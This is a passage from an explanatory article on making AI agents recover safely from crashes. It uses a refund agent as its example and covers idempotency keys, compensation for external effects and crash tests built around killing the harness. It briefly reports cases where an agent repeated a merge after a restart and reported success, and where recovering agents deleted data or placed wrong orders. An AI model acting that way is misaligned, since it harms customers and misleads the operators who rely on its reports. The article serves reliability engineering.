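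Scheduled jobs can restart work that someone thought they had stopped. If the returns agent starts at nine every morning, cancelling Monday's run doesn't affect Tuesday's. Closing the laptop may only postpone a job. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, skipped a scheduled task if the computer was asleep and then ran it when the computer woke, according to Anthropic's February announcement of the feature, quoted in Willison (2026). Hatchet can skip scheduled runs during a pause instead of queuing them. That works well for a daily report, but a shop that skips a refund run has to make sure the next run picks up the missed returns.

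## Choosing guarantees and testing them by killing the agent

A shop can protect its refund agent with journals, keys, saved approvals, snapshots and leases, and most harnesses already include some of these. Public reports suggest that these protections often disappoint users. Hapuarachchi collected such reports up to 9 November 2026, and only about one in seven describes a full recovery.

### What happened when people relied on recovery

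Hapuarachchi examined 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-running agents and 12 research systems, and graded the public evidence for eight recovery mechanisms in each. The highest grade required a report from an identifiable person who had used the mechanism in real work. Of the 128 such reports, 19 described full recovery, 54 described partial recovery, 45 described failure and 10 were unclear.

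| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Reading saved logs to diagnose and repair a run | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks together | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for external effects | 0 | – |

Of the 27 attempts to resume from a checkpoint, 13 failed and 13 partly worked. Typically, users had to delete stale locks by hand before a session would resume, or the session came back without its settings. Saved logs were the only mechanism with no outright failures, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

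Two of the undo cases show how a feature can work as designed and still lose work. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran its `/undo` command to remove a bad edit and also lost some of their own uncommitted changes. According to Aider's *Git integration*, Aider guards against this kind of loss by committing any changes already in a file before editing it, which keeps the user's work separate from the agent's. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a user found that the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Both users were wrong about which changes the undo covered. An employee could make the same mistake by assuming that restoring a refund run had also taken back the payment.

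None of the 38 harnesses and long-running runtimes could compensate for an agent's external effects. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, reverse some of their own writes when a later step fails. Six research systems at least document compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone operating 11 of the 12 research systems. A shop that wants automatic compensation would therefore probably have to build it. (Hapuarachchi is a co-author of RAC, one of the research systems.)

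These figures don't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many times people had used each feature. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people mostly open when something breaks. The study also counts at most one report for each mechanism in each system, so a feature that worked a million times and failed once could appear as a single failure. The reports are more useful as a list of things to test.

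Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more focus on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. They propose scoring agents on whether they change and recover state correctly, as well as on the quality of their answers.

### A default for each kind of tool

The right response to an interrupted call depends mainly on what the tool does. The table gives a reasonable default for each kind.

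| Kind of tool | Default after a crash | Evidence needed to continue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Run it again | None | A repeated query, whose answer may have changed |
| Naturally repeatable, such as setting a status | Run it again if the record hasn't changed in the meantime | The record's current version | One extra read, and storage for the version number |
| Accepts an idempotency key | Resend the saved request with the saved key | The request, key, supplier and time of first sending | A write to disk before every call |
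| Can be compensated, such as a refundable booking | Find out whether it happened, then keep it or cancel it | A reference or status from the service | A delay, and possibly a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible, with no key | Don't resend, and pass the case to a person if the service can't settle it | The service's record of the effect, or proof that the call can no longer take effect | Operator time, and a waiting customer |

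Many tools fit more than one row, and the harness should use the first that applies. An $80 refund is hard to reverse, but the harness can safely resend it while the payment service still recognises its idempotency key. Once the key expires, the refund moves to the last row. Unclassified tools belong there too, because they may be unsafe to repeat.

A coding agent's shell tool can belong in any row, depending on the command. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak separates commands that a harness can simply rerun, such as a text search or a compilation, from those that change what other people see, such as pushing code or opening a ticket. The harness therefore has to classify each shell command and treat any it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

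For the refund run, the defaults work out as follows:

1. The order lookup only reads data, so the harness can repeat it. If an employee has already approved the refund, the harness should also keep the saved result, which shows what the employee's decision was based on, and read the order again just before paying.
2. The harness can show the approval request again at the cost of a few seconds of an employee's time. Before using a saved "yes", it needs a record, stored apart from the checkpoints, that the answer is unused and hasn't expired.
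3. For the payment, the harness resends the request with the saved key. If the key has expired, it queries the payment service, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it passes the case to an employee. The remaining steps wait until the outcome is known.
4. The order update is safe to repeat, but it needs the payment confirmation as evidence. The approval isn't enough, since it shows only that somebody agreed to the refund.
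5. The email is irreversible and the mail service accepts no key, so strictly it belongs with an employee, but the shop can reasonably let the harness check the Sent folder and resend the email if it isn't there.

The email is an exception because a duplicate does little harm. If the stock-ordering agent used the same mail tool to send a supplier an order, a duplicate might cause a second delivery, so the harness should stop and ask.

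#### When the machinery is worth its cost

The extra computing time is usually small. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang and colleagues tested a runtime that compares an action's result with what was approved before saving it. This typically added about a millisecond on 18 simulated business tasks. In a separate database test, checking that nothing could bypass the comparison raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which is still far less than a language model call takes.

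Building and testing such a system takes more work. Jarmak added durable execution to a media system and needed 11,662 lines of code in 45 files, including 4,665 lines of tests. The workflow itself was a small part of the work, most of which went into stable identifiers, outside requests that are safe to repeat, fault tests and reconciliation with stored data.

Jarmak suggests deciding whether an agent needs a workflow engine by asking whether a crash would put valuable unfinished work at risk, whether the run waits for outside events, and whether it has irreversible effects. For the refund run, the answer to all three is yes. An agent that reads yesterday's returns each morning and writes a summary for staff meets none of these conditions, so a timer, a lock and a fresh read of the data are enough. If it crashes, the shop can run it again.

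A workflow engine can bring large benefits for the right kind of work. Jarmak cites a report from Netflix that its cloud operations service lost about 4 percent of deployments to temporary failures before adopting one, and 0.0001 percent afterwards. The figures come from the team that made the change. The change also altered how the service handled retries and compensation, so the engine may not account for all of the improvement.

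### Where the guarantee belongs

Researchers and developers disagree about which part of the system should prevent a repeated refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* argues for the tool's contract, which is what the service promises about repeated requests. For faults that an immediate check of the service's records could not resolve, the contract accounted for 81 percent of the explained variation in duplicates and the model for 8 percent. In a comparison of four harnesses, the choice of harness accounted for none of it.

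Even with an ideal client-side safeguard that could detect requests still in flight, only 87 percent of runs in Li's tests had every effect exactly once. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from requests without keys that the network delivered twice, which no client can prevent. When a layer automatically attached a key to every write, 99 percent of runs had every effect exactly once.

Khan argues that a framework that offers to resume runs should state exactly what a resume repeats, and that developers should be able to test that guarantee. The five frameworks in Khan's study all behaved differently, so a developer who moves a refund workflow from one to another could lose protection against repeated payments without getting an error or a warning.

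Harnesses hardly mattered in Li's study and differed greatly in Khan's because Li kept the harness running and Khan killed it. In LIMBO, Li's test, only the service misbehaved, so the agent still had its conversation and keys. Each run in a production harness also began with an empty folder and a fresh set of harness files, so there was no earlier session to restore. Under these conditions a harness mostly passes messages between the model and its tools, which four harnesses can easily do equally well. Khan removed the model and killed the process, so the framework's storage and recovery code determined what ran next.

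Both matter for the $80 refund. Suppose the payment service accepts keys and its reply gets lost. If the harness is still running, the agent can resend the refund with the key "return-4471-item-1", whichever harness the shop uses. If the harness has died, its replacement may load that key from the journal, or it may run the payment step again and create a new one. The service meets its guarantee either way, but the customer gets $80 if the key is reused and may get $160 if the key is new. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues found new keys after injected crashes, which suggests that this risk is real.

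Other systems put the guarantee in a transactional layer. Cordon and Atomix hold effects back until a task may commit, and the runtime built by Zhang and colleagues also checks the result. This check can catch mistakes that a key can't. In one test, the researchers set up a database so that an approved update also added an extra row, lost a row or changed a value. Ordinary transactions committed all 27 incorrect results, while the runtime rejected them all before they became permanent. The method is strongest for databases and files, where the layer can inspect a change before saving it. With a remote payment service, it can often only check afterwards.

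The remaining approach makes developers responsible for writing steps that are safe to repeat. LlamaIndex, Temporal and Google's Agent Development Kit all rely on this to some extent. A good argument for it is that only someone who understands the business can specify that one line of a return justifies one refund. But it assumes that the developer reads the warning and applies it to every tool. It also works poorly when a model writes the program during the run, as in the AppWorld tasks that Trofimov and Novikov studied, because no developer sees the code before it runs.

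For a refund, these approaches work better together than separately. The developer defines what counts as one refund, the harness saves that refund's key before sending the request, and the service recognises a repeated request. If any of these is missing, a crash can produce a second payment. A transactional layer adds less here but would be valuable for an agent that mostly edits the shop's own database.

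None of this stops a recovering agent from making a new mistake, such as the deletions and wrong orders that Trofimov and Novikov found. They recommend limiting what an agent may write during recovery and treating the record of interrupted work as evidence of what happened, not as permission to do more. After a crash, a harness could let the refund agent finish return 4471 but block changes to any other order until that case is closed.

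### The crash check

A shop can find out whether its harness keeps its promises by killing it at the worst moment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends choosing the step with the most dangerous external effect, and killing the worker after the effect has happened but before the harness has recorded it. For the refund, the test could go like this:

1. Connect the agent to a test payment service that keeps its own ledger.
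2. Have the service record the refund but hold back its reply.
3. Kill the harness with SIGKILL.
4. Start a new process with only the storage that would survive a real crash.
5. Compare the ledger with the harness's report.

If the new process has a saved key, it should resend the request with that key, receive the original confirmation and leave one refund in the ledger. If it has no saved key, it should stop and report that the outcome is unknown, unless the service can show that the refund went through. The harness fails the test if the ledger has two refunds, or if it reports the refund as done or not done without evidence, even if the report happens to be right.

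Jarmak ran a similar test on an agent pipeline that merges code. When a simple version was killed after requesting a merge, it requested the merge again on restart and reported success. A guarded version requested only one merge, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. A dashboard that counts completed runs would rank the simple version higher, although that version had repeated the request without telling anyone.

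#### Making sure the test can fail

A crash test can pass because the kill came at the wrong moment. If the test program waits two seconds and then kills the harness, the kill may come before the request or after the final record, depending on how fast the run goes. It is better to trigger the kill from an event, such as the payment service writing to its ledger. Khan similarly used a marker in the file system to time one of the kills. The test program should also check the exit status to confirm that SIGKILL ended the process. If the payment step finished normally first, the trial is invalid and doesn't count as a pass.

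Jarmak also recommends testing a deliberately naive version that restarts from the first step without keys or checks. It should pay twice whenever it is killed after the payment. If it doesn't, the test may be suppressing payments, killing the process at the wrong time or giving the new process information that a real crash would have destroyed.

The same test should also cover kills before the request goes out, while it is on its way, after the reply arrives and after the harness records the result. Killing the replacement during recovery and restarting with a newer version of the code are also worth testing. Jarmak cites a study of data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed as failures accumulated, so one successful restart doesn't show that the next will go as well.

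A test should compare the final state with what the task required, not just count repeated calls. For the refund, that means checking for one payment of $80 to the right customer, one closed return and no changes to other orders. Trofimov and Novikov tried an automatic rule that looked for repeated calls after a failure. It found 75 percent of the duplications but only 41 percent of all the harm, because it couldn't detect a wrong order or a deletion that happened for the first time.

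Tests with recorded model replies are cheap and easy to repeat, and they show whether the harness recovers correctly from a known sequence of calls. They can't show whether a model will rewrite the request or choose a new key after a restart, so a team also needs some tests with a live model.

The results apply only to the versions and settings that the shop tested. In an early trial, Khan found that one CrewAI configuration saved no checkpoint files, then withdrew the finding when the same configuration saved them in an environment with pinned package versions. Jarmak also cautions that a run that passed all 13 of its checks after a kill covered only one kill point in one configuration. The crash check is worth repeating whenever the framework, the storage or the payment service's interface changes.

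#### Restarting after the result is saved

A test should also check whether the rest of the work continues correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running 18 simulated shopping, customer support and travel tasks five times in each of six scenarios, for a total of 540 runs. After the original process ended, two new processes each read the saved state and decided whether the next step could start, for a total of 1,080 checks. The table shows the results for each scenario, out of 90 runs.

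| Scenario | Correct result saved | Final record saved | Next step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process finishes normally | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| It stops before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It stops after saving the result but before the final record | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| It stops after the final record | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| It skips a write, then stops before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It skips a write, then stops after the final record | 35 | 90 | 35 |

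The new processes never allowed the next step without a valid result, and never allowed it twice for the same run. In the last row, skipping a write did not change the final result in 35 runs, and the runtime let those continue. It recorded a rejection for the other 55. The runs replayed recorded tool calls on local copies of the data, and the runtime compared each result with one saved from an earlier clean run. A real refund has no saved result to compare against, so the shop would have to work out the expected result from the approval and its own rules.

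The third row shows the drawback of this caution. In 90 runs the result was correct, but the process had died before writing the final record, so the next step never started. In the refund agent's case, the customer would have the $80, but the return would stay open and no email would go out. The new processes in the test only read existing records and did not try to rebuild missing ones, so someone would have had to reconcile these runs before they could continue.

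A harness could do much of this automatically by querying the payment service and writing the missing record. That code would need its own crash check, because a faulty repair routine could close unpaid returns or pay others twice. Jarmak cites a study of cloud incidents in which the attempted recovery did more damage than the original fault.

The crash check should include a deadline, because a harness that stops safely but never finishes the case would pass any test that only counts duplicate payments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires that accepted work either finishes or stays visibly pending. For a refund, the shop might require that within an hour of a crash, either the run has finished or the case is on an employee's list with the amount, the key and the last known status of the payment.
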